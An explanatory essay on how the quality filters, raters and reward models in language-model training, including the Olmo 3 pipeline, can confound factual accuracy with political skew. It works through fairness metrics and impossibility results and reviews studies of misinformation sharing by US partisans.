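# Separating factual accuracy from ideological skew in the filters and feedback that train language models

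## Where do judgments of quality and truth enter a language model's training?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then on examples and ratings that teach it to answer questions the way they want. In the first stage they discard web pages that seem not worth learning from, and in the second they mark down answers that seem bad. Some of these choices concern whether a text is true, but many concern something else, and any of them can affect the political left and right unequally.

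Suppose a developer runs a filter over a large collection of political web pages, and it removes 10% of the left-leaning pages and 20% of the right-leaning ones. The difference between these shares is a removal gap, and it is consistent with two explanations. The right-leaning pages may contain falsehoods more often (a base-rate difference), in which case the filter is working as intended. Or the filter may be removing right-leaning pages that are just as accurate as the left-leaning pages it keeps (unequal treatment). Both could be true at once, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell. The distinction matters because, under US federal purchasing rules, models should be both truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One way to start investigating is to examine what the filter responds to, which depends on where in training it is used.

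### From web crawl to base model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute, unlike most developers, released the data and code for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots run from mid-2013 to late 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents.

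Site blocklists come first. The Olmo 3 team dropped every page whose web address contained a banned word, mainly to remove spam and adult content, and lost 0.9% of the pool. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, describes a broader public blocklist whose categories include adult sites, malware, phishing and fake news. Whoever compiled the fake-news category judged truth site by site, and a developer who uses the list adopts those judgments. Because the list blocks whole sites, it also removes accurate pages on them, such as a weather report.

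Mechanical rules remove far more. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, limits on document length alone removed 40% of the pool. Other rules removed pages with too many symbols, repetitive text or languages other than English. After the team also deleted duplicates, 9.7 billion documents remained.

The next step is the quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which web text is good enough to train on. A classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Ettinger and colleagues used two collections of chatbot conversations, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum as "good" examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as "bad" ones. A page's quality score therefore measures how much the page resembles a helpful explanation or a chatbot's reply.

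They then sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, and ranked the pages within each topic by score. They removed the bottom 40% of each topic and included the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data. A political page is therefore ranked only against other political pages, and its classifier score determines whether it is kept. Repetition also changes how much of each side the model sees, so a count of removed pages misses part of the filter's effect. Separately, the team adjusted the mix of topics and gave science and software a much larger share, which changes the amount of political text without anyone judging a political page.

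No one checks a claim at any point in this sequence, which is common. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a quality classifier that uses statistics about characters, words and sentences and was trained on manually annotated documents. Such a filter can catch a page of broken fragments, but a grammatical hoax will pass. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), on a collection of openly licensed text, states that it aims to keep "high-quality text under some notion of quality", which openly leaves quality loosely defined. That project took its quality classifier from the same open recipe that the Olmo 3 team followed, but set an extremely low threshold to remove only noisy text. Two developers can therefore share a notion of quality and still discard very different amounts of text.

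Some quality filters do consider factual accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) scores each web document for factual accuracy, grammar, coherence, depth, safety and several other properties, and keeps only documents whose combined score counts as high quality. *CORTEX* (2026) likewise treats factual accuracy and quality of expression as separate items when comparing pipelines. But a combined score can hide which property led to a page's rejection, and an automatic accuracy score is itself a judgment that somebody would need to check.

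A toxicity filter is a rule or classifier that removes text judged abusive, hateful or obscene. The crudest kind is a list of bad words, which is an option in the pipeline behind C4, a widely used web dataset. A word list removes news reports that quote a slur as well as posts that use one. Other developers train a classifier, as the JoyAI team did for "sensitive" content. The web pipeline for Olmo 3 has no separate toxicity step.

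Occasionally a filter targets political topics directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers grouped Russian-language text into 200 clusters by vocabulary. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics, removing accurate pages along with inaccurate ones.

### From base model to chatbot

Training on the surviving text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example requests. The chat version of Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million requests, and other companies' models wrote many of the answers. To filter these examples, Ettinger and colleagues ran computer code against tests and discarded what failed, which is as close as any stage gets to checking the truth.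 They also removed examples that mentioned other model developers, and ones whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". That last filter may be reasonable for their purposes, but it removes text because of the values it reflects, whether or not the text is false.

In the next stage, a rater, meaning a person or model that labels text or compares a model's answers during training, looks at two or more answers to the same request and picks the best. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the "human preferences" in the technical literature are the judgments of human raters, and that project managers or clients often decide which values those raters should prioritise. Increasingly, the rater is a model. For part of the Olmo 3 data, GPT-4.1 scored four answers to each request, and the team kept the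 best as "chosen" and the worst as "rejected". For another part, the developers used no rater and took a large model's answer as the good one and a much smaller model's answer as the bad one.

Many developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a model that scores answers and so steers later training. The usual method gives each answer a score *r* and adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices:

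probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point above B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The reward model gives each answer only a single number. One rater may have preferred A because B contained an error, another because B was rude, and a third because they disliked B's politics. All three choices raise A's score relative to B's, and the score doesn't record the reasons. The Olmo 3 team skipped the reward model and adjusted the language model directly towards the chosen answers, but this method also loses the reasons, because its data record only which answer was chosen.

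The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues could use a simple program that compares the result with a known solution and returns 1 or 0. Open-ended conversation has no single correct answer, so a second language model scored the answers. When an answer comes with a reference to compare against, this second model is instructed to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, appropriate level of detail", among other things, and to give one score from 1 to 10. Some of the conversations in the source data are political debates. An answer in a debate about immigration could lose points for a wrong statistic or for being dull, and either loss would affect training in the same way.

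### What the judgments are about

Judgments of accuracy, writing quality, offensiveness and preference recur throughout training. These four properties are easy to distinguish in theory, but developers can seldom check accuracy across billions of pages, so they substitute a property that is easier to measure.

Writing quality is the most common substitute for accuracy. This is partly reasonable because an edited encyclopedia article is usually both better written and more accurate than a spam page. But the link is weakest in the cases that matter most for politics, where polished propaganda scores well and a correct but badly spelled forum post scores poorly. Offensiveness can also stand in for accuracy. One step in preparing the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data is called "domain specific accuracy filtering". For code, this means running tests, but for chat it means deleting conversations tagged "unsafe",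 even though they may be accurate.

Raters can prefer an answer for reasons other than accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues found that model raters tend to favour longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the winning answer was longer by at least 538 word fragments, and the team had to cap the length difference in its chat data. Length is easy to see and correct, but a rater who believes a false claim will also tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and comparing lengths won't reveal that bias.

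This makes the gap between the 10% and 20% in the opening example harder to interpret. If the filter scores style, a higher rate of falsehood on one side does not directly explain the gap. The gap might come from differences in how the two sides write, or in how much of their text is on blogs rather than newspaper sites. Anyone who defends the filter by pointing to misinformation would first have to show that the filter responds to misinformation.

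### Misinformation, facts and values

Researchers usually define misinformation as false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Many reserve "disinformation" for the deliberate kind. In addition to judging whether claims are false or misleading, studies often assess the publisher.

A false claim contradicts the evidence. An example is "US unemployment stood at 25% in 2019", when it was below 4%. A misleading claim may be accurate word for word and still leave a wrong impression. "Burglaries in the village rose by 50%" sounds alarming if readers aren't told that the number rose from two to three. An unreliable source is a publisher with a record of false or misleading claims. Rating sources takes much less work than judging individual claims, because one rating covers every page on a site, but it can't establish whether any single page is accurate.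 Judging misleading claims takes the most discretion, because somebody has to decide what impression a reader would form and which missing context mattered.

Evidence can settle only some political questions. "Did the US federal minimum wage rise in 2009?" is a factual question, and the answer is yes. "Should the state guarantee that anyone who works full time can support a family?" is a value question, because two people could agree on every relevant fact and still answer differently. Many political questions mix the two. "Would a higher minimum wage do more good than harm?" depends partly on how many workers would gain income and how many would lose their jobs, which economists can study, and partly on how to weigh one group against the other, which measurement cannot settle. A rater who marks down an answer to such a question might be correcting an error about jobs or penalizing a set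 of priorities. Accuracy justifies treating answers differently only on the factual part.

### Placing text and people on a left–right scale

To compute a removal gap, researchers must first label texts as left-leaning or right-leaning. They can give every article its outlet's label, which is quick, but a football report in a conservative newspaper then counts as right-wing text. Alternatively, they can label each article separately. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) combines datasets of both kinds, and only two of its news collections have article-level labels. Where a collection distinguished extreme from moderate positions, the paper reduces its five categories to left, centre and right. This removes a distinction that matters for work on misinformation, because a fringe site and a mainstream newspaper on the same side then get the same label.

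Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, needed to label hundreds of thousands of documents, including samples of the Olmo 3 training data, so they used language models as classifiers. Documents with no political content or no evident lean went into a "neutral" class. The researchers tested the method on news articles from widely read US outlets that people had already labelled. It found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often classed the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral. At those rates, a collection with 1,000 articles from each side would appear unbalanced, because the method would correctly identify 750 right-leaning articles and only 590 left-leaning ones. On a smaller set drawn from training data, it did better, finding 89% and 81% respectively.

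Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Ceron and colleagues measured how well two annotators agreed on whether 200 training documents supported or opposed particular policies. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, they averaged 0.66, with 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

To measure the political leanings of people, such as the raters who compare answers, researchers mostly ask them in surveys which party they identify with, or where they place themselves between "very liberal" and "very conservative". To measure the leanings of models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from online questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They scored how consistently each model agreed or disagreed with the statements across eight policy areas.

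A single left–right line is a simplification, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. A voter who wants higher taxes and stricter abortion laws does not fit well anywhere on it, and neither does a libertarian. Researchers keep it because it is well established in political science and works at scale. Most of them base it on the two US parties, so that left means liberal or Democratic and right means conservative or Republican. They do this largely because much of the labelled text is American and in English, ratings of US news outlets are easy to obtain, and a two-party system supplies one group per side. Findings based on that scale may not hold in countries with five or six sizeable parties, where "the right" can include both a party that trusts the national broadcaster and one that campaigns against it.

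## What would a neutral filter look like, and why do removal rates not reveal one?

Once researchers have sorted texts into left and right, they can calculate the removal gap by subtracting one side's removal rate from the other's. It is harder to know what gap to expect from a neutral filter, partly because people mean different things by "neutral". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The paper notes that one could judge this by an action's consequences or by the intent behind it, and that both are hard to establish. A filter's removals are easier to count, and statisticians have three standards for comparing them.

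### Three standards of neutrality

The simplest standard is that the filter removes the same share of left-leaning and right-leaning text, which statisticians call statistical parity. An auditor can check it without knowing which texts are true, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. But the standard ignores accuracy. If one side publishes more falsehoods, the filter can equalise removal rates only by applying a looser test to that side's text or a stricter one to the other's. Fisher and colleagues warn that pursuing neutrality may then mean accepting misinformation.

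A standard of equal error rates takes accuracy into account. It requires a filter to have the same true positive rate (the share of false content it catches) and the same false positive rate (the share of accurate content it wrongly removes) for left-leaning and right-leaning content. This standard comes closest to ruling out unequal treatment because it compares the two sides separately on accurate text and on false text. To apply it, however, an auditor needs reference labels, which are judgments of whether each text is true or false, to check the filter against.

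Someone who sees only the discarded pages might prefer a filter whose removals are equally accurate on both sides. If 60% of the left-leaning pages it removes are false, then 60% of the right-leaning pages it removes should be false too. Otherwise, the average removal is better justified on one side than on the other.

### Three filters with the same removal gap

For each side, the removal rate depends on three numbers:

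removal rate = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Here p is the share of that side's text that is false, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. The first term is the false text the filter catches, and the second is the accurate text it removes by mistake. The removal rate depends on all three numbers, so very different filters can have the same rate.

Suppose that 5% of left-leaning text and 15% of right-leaning text is false, and that a filter removes 80% of false text and 5% of accurate text, whichever side it comes from. It then removes 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75% of left-leaning text and 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 16.25% of right-leaning text. The filter has the same error rates for both sides, yet it removes almost twice as large a share of right-leaning text.

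(b) Now suppose that 10% of the text on each side is false, and that the filter again catches 80% of it. The filter also wrongly removes 0.83% of accurate left-leaning text and 9.17% of accurate right-leaning text. The overall removal rates are again 8.75% and 16.25%, but an accurate page is now eleven times as likely to be removed if it leans right.

(c) Again, 10% of each side's text is false, but the people who labelled it made mistakes that favoured the left. They passed half of the false left-leaning text as accurate and marked some accurate right-leaning text as false. They therefore labelled 5% of the left's text and 15% of the right's as false. A developer trains a filter to copy these labels, and it removes 80% of the text labelled false and 5% of the text labelled accurate. The removal rates are the same as before. An auditor who uses the same labels will find equal error rates,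 as in (a), and pass the filter.

The table gives the rates that someone who knew the truth would calculate.

| Case | Side | False text (p) | False text caught (t) | Accurate text removed (f) | Removal rate | Removed text that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Left | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.75% | 45.7% |
| (a) | Right | 15% | 80% | 5% | 16.25% | 73.8% |
| (b) | Left | 10% | 80% | 0.83% | 8.75% | 91.4% |
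| (b) | Right | 10% | 80% | 9.17% | 16.25% | 49.2% |
| (c) | Left | 10% | 42.5% | 5% | 8.75% | 48.6% |
| (c) | Right | 10% | 80% | 9.17% | 16.25% | 49.2% |

The last column can mislead as badly as the removal rates. In (a), where the error rates are equal, removed left-leaning text is much less likely to be false than removed right-leaning text, so an auditor who relied on that column would wrongly conclude that the filter is biased against the left. In (c), the two shares almost match, even though the filter misses more than half of the false left-leaning text and only a fifth of the false right-leaning text.

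Suspension rates on social media also cannot show by themselves whether a policy is biased. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags supporting Biden or Trump before the 2020 US election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 4.5% of the Biden group and 19.6% of the Trump group. The Trump group had also shared more links to low-quality news sites. The paper concludes that the unequal sanctions are not diagnostic of bias "one way or the other".

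### Splitting the gap into its sources

If an auditor does know p, t and f for each side, simple algebra divides the removal gap between them. Write Δ for the right's value minus the left's, and "mean" for the average of the two sides. The difference between two products always splits like this:

Δ(x·y) = mean y·Δx + mean x·Δy

Applying the rule to each term of the removal rate gives:

Δ(p·t) = mean t·Δp + mean p·Δt

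Δ((1 − p)·f) = −mean f·Δp + (1 − mean p)·Δf

The minus sign appears because the share of accurate text falls by as much as the share of false text rises. Adding the two lines gives the whole gap:

removal gap = Δp·(mean t − mean f) + mean p·Δt + (1 − mean p)·Δf

The first part comes from the difference in base rates. The other parts come from the filter catching more of one side's falsehoods and wrongly removing more of one side's accurate text.

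In (a), the error rates are equal, so the entire gap comes from the difference in base rates (0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5 percentage points). In (b), the base rates are equal and the filter catches the same share of falsehoods on both sides, so the entire gap comes from wrongly removed text (0.90 × 0.0833 = 7.5 points). In (c), an auditor using the biased labels would attribute all 7.5 points to the base rates. With correct labels, half of the gap comes from the left's uncaught falsehoods and half from the right's wrongly removed accurate pages.

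*Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) traces this way of splitting a difference to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a method in 1955 for questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different age structures. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression, and Oaxaca used his to estimate discrimination against female workers. The versions give the same result when the outcome is a yes or no and the explanatory variable is a set of categories. A filter meets both conditions because it removes or keeps each text, and each text is either false or accurate. The method needs only the rates, so a developer could release them without releasing the texts.

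Both sources can contribute to the gap at once. Suppose that, behind the removal rates of 10% and 20% in the example that opened the previous section, 10% of left-leaning pages and 20% of right-leaning pages are false. The filter removes 5% of accurate pages on both sides, but it removes only 55% of false left-leaning pages, compared with 80% of false right-leaning ones. By the formula, 6.25 points of the 10-point gap come from the base rates and 3.75 from leniency towards false left-leaning pages.

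These figures depend partly on a convention. Kitagawa's formula averages the two sides' rates, but as Oaxaca and Sierminska note, an analyst could use either side's rates as the standard. The base-rate difference would account for 5 points of this gap with the left's rates as the standard, and 7.5 with the right's. An auditor should probably report the range, since nothing in the data favours one choice.

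### Why no filter can meet every standard

It would be convenient if a good enough filter satisfied all three standards at once. With different base rates, this is usually impossible.

The conflict between equal removal rates and equal error rates follows from the formula. If t and f are the same on both sides, the removal gap is Δp·(t − f). This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case the filter removes accurate text at the same rate as false text and is useless. To remove 12.5% from each side and still catch 80% of falsehoods, filter (a) would have to wrongly remove 8.9% of accurate left-leaning text and only 0.6% of accurate right-leaning text.

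*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves a related result in a study of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Applied to a filter, ProPublica's standard would be equal error rates, and the company's would be equal accuracy among removed items.

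Let v be the share of removed items that are really false. By definition, v = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f), and rearranging this gives Chouldechova's identity:

f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t

If a filter catches the same share of falsehoods on both sides (t) and the same share of its removals are false (v), but the base rates of falsehood (p) differ, then the share of accurate text it wrongly removes (f) has to differ too. With the base rates from (a), suppose a filter catches 80% of falsehoods and half of what it removes on each side is accurate. It must then wrongly remove 4.2% of accurate left-leaning text and 14.1% of accurate right-leaning text. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that met the company's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

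*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes the exceptions to this result. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the system never produces a false positive. A web filter could come close to having no false positives by removing only blatant hoaxes, but it would leave most other falsehoods in.

Many filters score pages before anyone chooses a cutoff, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the conflict also exists for scores. Suppose each page's score is an estimated probability that the page is false. The paper's first condition is calibration within each group, meaning that 30% of the left-leaning pages scored 0.3 are false, as are 30% of the right-leaning pages with that score. The other two conditions are that false pages receive the same average score on both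 sides, and that accurate pages do too.

A short argument shows why these conditions clash. Calibration makes each side's average score equal to its share of false pages, p. Let x be the average score of false pages and y the average score of accurate ones, the same on both sides. Then for each side:

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, and therefore y = (1 − x)·p/(1 − p)

If p differs between the sides, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, so that every score is exactly right. A system can therefore meet the conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a system that nearly meets the conditions must have nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges, so replacing a classifier with a panel of experts wouldn't help.

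In politics, therefore, critics can nearly always find a standard by which a filter is biased, and its defenders can often find one by which it is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which standard to give up. Equal error rates seem the natural standard to keep for separating accuracy from slant, but they also have a problem.

### When one rule produces different error rates

The standard of equal accuracy among removed items resembles the outcome test, which economists have long used and which Gary Becker proposed for lending. The test is based on how decisions turn out. If police searches of one group find contraband less often than searches of another, officers are presumably searching the first group on weaker suspicion.

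*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how this inference can fail. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time, even though the officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

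Finding the threshold officers use would require looking at the drivers they only just decided to search. The success rate averages over all searched drivers, including those far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is spread within each group. Statisticians call this infra-marginality because the average includes cases away from the margin where the decision changes.

The outcome test can even point to the wrong group. Simoiu and colleagues construct two imaginary worlds. In both, officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Red drivers seem to be treated more harshly in both worlds, because they are searched more often and less successfully. In the first world they are, since officers search red drivers when the chance of guilt is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%. In the second, the threshold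 for blue drivers is 25%, so blue drivers face the harsher rule. The researchers then developed a test that estimates these thresholds, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice too.

Error rates have the same weakness, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues. Suppose that among both left-leaning and right-leaning pages, 60% of those with sensational headlines are false, compared with 2% of the rest. Suppose also that 10% of left-leaning pages and 30% of right-leaning pages have sensational headlines. A filter that removes every page with a sensational headline, and no others, applies the same rule to both sides, but it wrongly removes 4.3% of accurate left-leaning pages and 14.9% of accurate right-leaning pages.

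People disagree about whether that filter is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that treating cases with similar risk similarly is often preferable, even if error rates then differ between groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness. But a publisher of accurate right-leaning pages could reasonably object that it is losing readers because of other people's falsehoods.

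Whether a filter is neutral depends largely on whether it uses the best evidence available. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Within each neighbourhood, black and white applicants default equally often, so the bank's scores are calibrated, but it turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, which is illegal in US lending. Blocking whole websites is similar when a developer could have checked the individual pages. Applying the same rule to both sides is a good defence only if the rule doesn't discard information that would have cleared accurate pages.

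Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate a filter, but they don't by themselves establish that it responds to politics. Nor do equal rates establish that it is neutral, since a filter could apply different thresholds to the two sides and still have similar error rates.

### How political side can affect removal

Political side can affect removal rates through accuracy or directly. Outlets and authors on one side may publish more falsehoods, and a filter that catches false text can then remove more of that side's text because of the difference in base rates alone. Side may also affect removal directly, which is unequal treatment, as when a rater marks down a claim on seeing which party made it.

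Many real filters also score style, which adds further paths from side to removal. If the two sides write differently, a page's side affects its style, and its style affects whether it is removed, even among equally accurate pages. The headline filter above works this way. An auditor has to decide whether the style is a legitimate reason for removal, and the answer may depend on whether style predicts falsehood equally well on both sides.

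Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020) faced such decisions in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, a study of 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They collected the comments in January 2018, checked again in June, and counted those that had disappeared as moderated. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared significantly more often. They then compared comments with similar values on a list of "justifiable" variables, including swear words, the video's views, likes and dislikes, how extreme its publisher was, and whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in the video. With these variables balanced, the difference between left and right was no longer significant.

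That result counts against the idea that YouTube's moderators reacted to political side as such, but it depends on which variables the researchers adjusted for. They included dislikes, for example, because a disliked video may attract more complaints. If left-leaning viewers disliked and reported right-leaning videos for political reasons, dislikes would be part of how political side led to removal, and adjusting for them would hide some of the bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes the same point about redlining, where an analysis that controls for neighbourhood finds no discrimination because the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

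Leaving variables out is no safer, because an analyst who omits accuracy will mistake a difference in base rates for slant. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers who compare decision rates generally assume they have all the relevant variables. This is a strong assumption for political text, since accuracy is the most important variable and nobody observes it directly.

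### Why biased labels defeat an ordinary audit

Auditors use reference labels in place of the truth. Label bias occurs when the mistakes in those labels fall more heavily on one side, and an audit that uses them has the same bias. Filter (c) passed because its developer and its auditor relied on the same faulty judgments.

A perfect filter would fail the same audit. Suppose it removed exactly the 10% of text on each side that is really false. Checked against the labels in (c), it would seem to remove 5.3% of accurate left-leaning text and no accurate right-leaning text. It would also seem to catch every falsehood on the left but only two-thirds of those on the right. An auditor would report bias against the left, and a developer who adjusted the filter to correct that bias would make it worse.

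*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) shows that labelling mistakes can distort a classifier's measured error rates even when they don't favour either answer. If 40% of one group's labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier will agree with only 60% of them. It will agree with more of the labels in a group where fewer are wrong, so its error rates will look unequal only because the labels differ in quality.

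Criminal justice researchers face a well-studied version of this problem, because they want to know who commits another crime but mostly observe who gets arrested. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, reanalysed the COMPAS data on the assumption that white and black defendants reoffended equally often and that police had missed some of the white reoffenders. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored the missed reoffenders, the gaps in error rates were larger than in the original data, even though the base rates were now equal. They also found that even small biases in the labels can call an audit's conclusions into question, and that the observed data generally cannot rule out the extreme cases.

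Collecting more labels from the same people does not solve this. It reduces random error, so the auditor gets a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Agreement among labellers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, argues that shared political bias could explain agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. "As easily" is probably too strong for simple claims about dates or vote counts, but the worry is fair for claims that require interpretation. Whether actual fact-checkers are slanted is an empirical question that the algebra cannot answer. Jiang and colleagues simulated biased fact-checkers in their YouTube study and found that a slight bias did not change their result.

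### Is choosing what to check already political?

Even if the labels were perfect, a critic could object that somebody chose which topics to check. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the text on each side is false. Vaccine claims make up 80% of the false text on the right and 20% on the left, and the rest concerns nuclear power. A filter that checks only vaccine claims catches 80% of the false ones from either side, so an auditor who examines those claims will find equal error rates. Across all topics, however, the filter catches 64% of the right's falsehoods and 16% of the left's.

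Fact-checkers have this kind of discretion. According to Tech Policy Press' *Meta dropped fact checking because of politics*, Meta's systems picked out suspicious posts using signals such as user feedback and how fast a post spread, and its fact-checking partners then freely chose which claims to check. Some developers choose topics more bluntly. The TildeOpen team, for example, deleted whole clusters of Russian-language text.

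In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler criticise fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as if it were one, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argue that fact-checkers who do this assume there can be no genuine political debate about facts. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the critics had a selection problem of their own, because they drew their examples partly from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently. Her reply weakens their evidence about fact-checking as a profession, but it doesn't show that a choice of topics can be neutral.

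The best reply is that the choice involves values but does not bias every verdict. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. The summary of *Science, Values, and Objectivity* (2004) accepts that values affect which problems scientists investigate, and treats their role in the conduct of research as a further question. A laboratory that tests drinking water only for lead has made a choice about what matters, but its measurement of lead may still be correct. Similarly, a filter's verdicts on vaccine claims can be even-handed even if its coverage is lopsided.

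Auditors can also measure part of the lopsidedness. If they sample at random from all the political text, not just the topics the filter covers, unchecked falsehoods about nuclear power count as misses. The difference between 64% and 16% in the example then appears as a gap in true positive rates, so error rates capture more of the objection than its supporters acknowledge.

Auditors must still decide whether to count each page once or weight it by its readership or by the harm a false claim could do. If one side's falsehoods are fewer but more widely read, these choices could give opposite answers, and reference labels can't determine which is right. A developer can't achieve neutrality by checking nothing either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

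## Is misinformation unevenly spread across political sides?

A difference in base rates can explain why filters remove more content from one side only if that side produces more falsehoods. In the United States the right probably does, at least on social media. Studies covering 2016 to 2024 have repeatedly found that American conservatives share more links to unreliable sites than liberals do, even when Republicans rate the sites' reliability. But the size of the difference depends heavily on the topic, the country and the method, and shared links are not the same as the web pages in a training set.

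### Links shared before the 2020 election

Mosleh and four co-authors compared the news links that Trump and Biden supporters in their Twitter study had posted in the month before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers how trustworthy each of 60 news sites was, using the 20 sites with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news).

Many conservatives suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, so the researchers also asked 970 laypeople, with equal numbers from each political side, to rate news sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, this group gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post, the Daily Mail and The New York Times, and its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. By these ratings, the median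 Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. The Trump group still shared far more of these links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

Liberal bias among the raters is unlikely to explain that last result, but the raters judged a list that someone else had drawn up. If the list left out unreliable left-leaning sites, even an all-Republican panel couldn't add them. Laypeople may also distrust a site mainly because they have never heard of it, which would count against whichever side reads more small outlets.

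The researchers then simulated suspending users regardless of their politics, with a 1% chance of suspension for each link they shared to a low-quality site. According to the result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters would be suspended. The ratio is below four partly because a user can be suspended only once, so sharing four times as many links makes suspension less than four times as likely. The chance of suspension after *n* links is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 9.6% for ten links and 33.1% for forty.

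Twitter actually suspended 4.4 times as many Trump supporters, but the remainder can't be attributed to bias. The 1% figure is arbitrary, and a different figure would give a different ratio. Accounts in the Trump group were also more likely to be bots, by the researchers' estimates, and some users may have broken other rules.

Mosleh and colleagues found the same pattern in seven more datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries and the years 2016 to 2023. The figure of 16 countries comes from a survey experiment on false claims about Covid-19. The right may have been unusually prone to error on that topic, so the number of countries is less impressive than it sounds.

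### Posts flagged on X

Most posts contain no link, so studies of links miss them. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines individual posts on X (formerly Twitter). Users can propose a "Community Note" explaining why a post is misleading, and other users vote on whether the note is helpful. A bridging algorithm publishes the note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

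The researchers collected English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party, mostly from the accounts the poster followed. Of 218,382 proposed notes, 60% concerned posts by Republicans. Users who voted on the notes found 10.41% of those on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.78% of those on Democratic posts. That left 13,658 flagged posts by Republicans and 5,911 by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

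This ratio is the product of two others. Users proposed 1.50 times as many notes on Republican posts, and each of those notes was 1.54 times as likely to be rated helpful. After the researchers controlled for the topic and for the poster's followers, verified status and number of posts, the odds of a helpful rating were still 63% higher for a note on a Republican's post.

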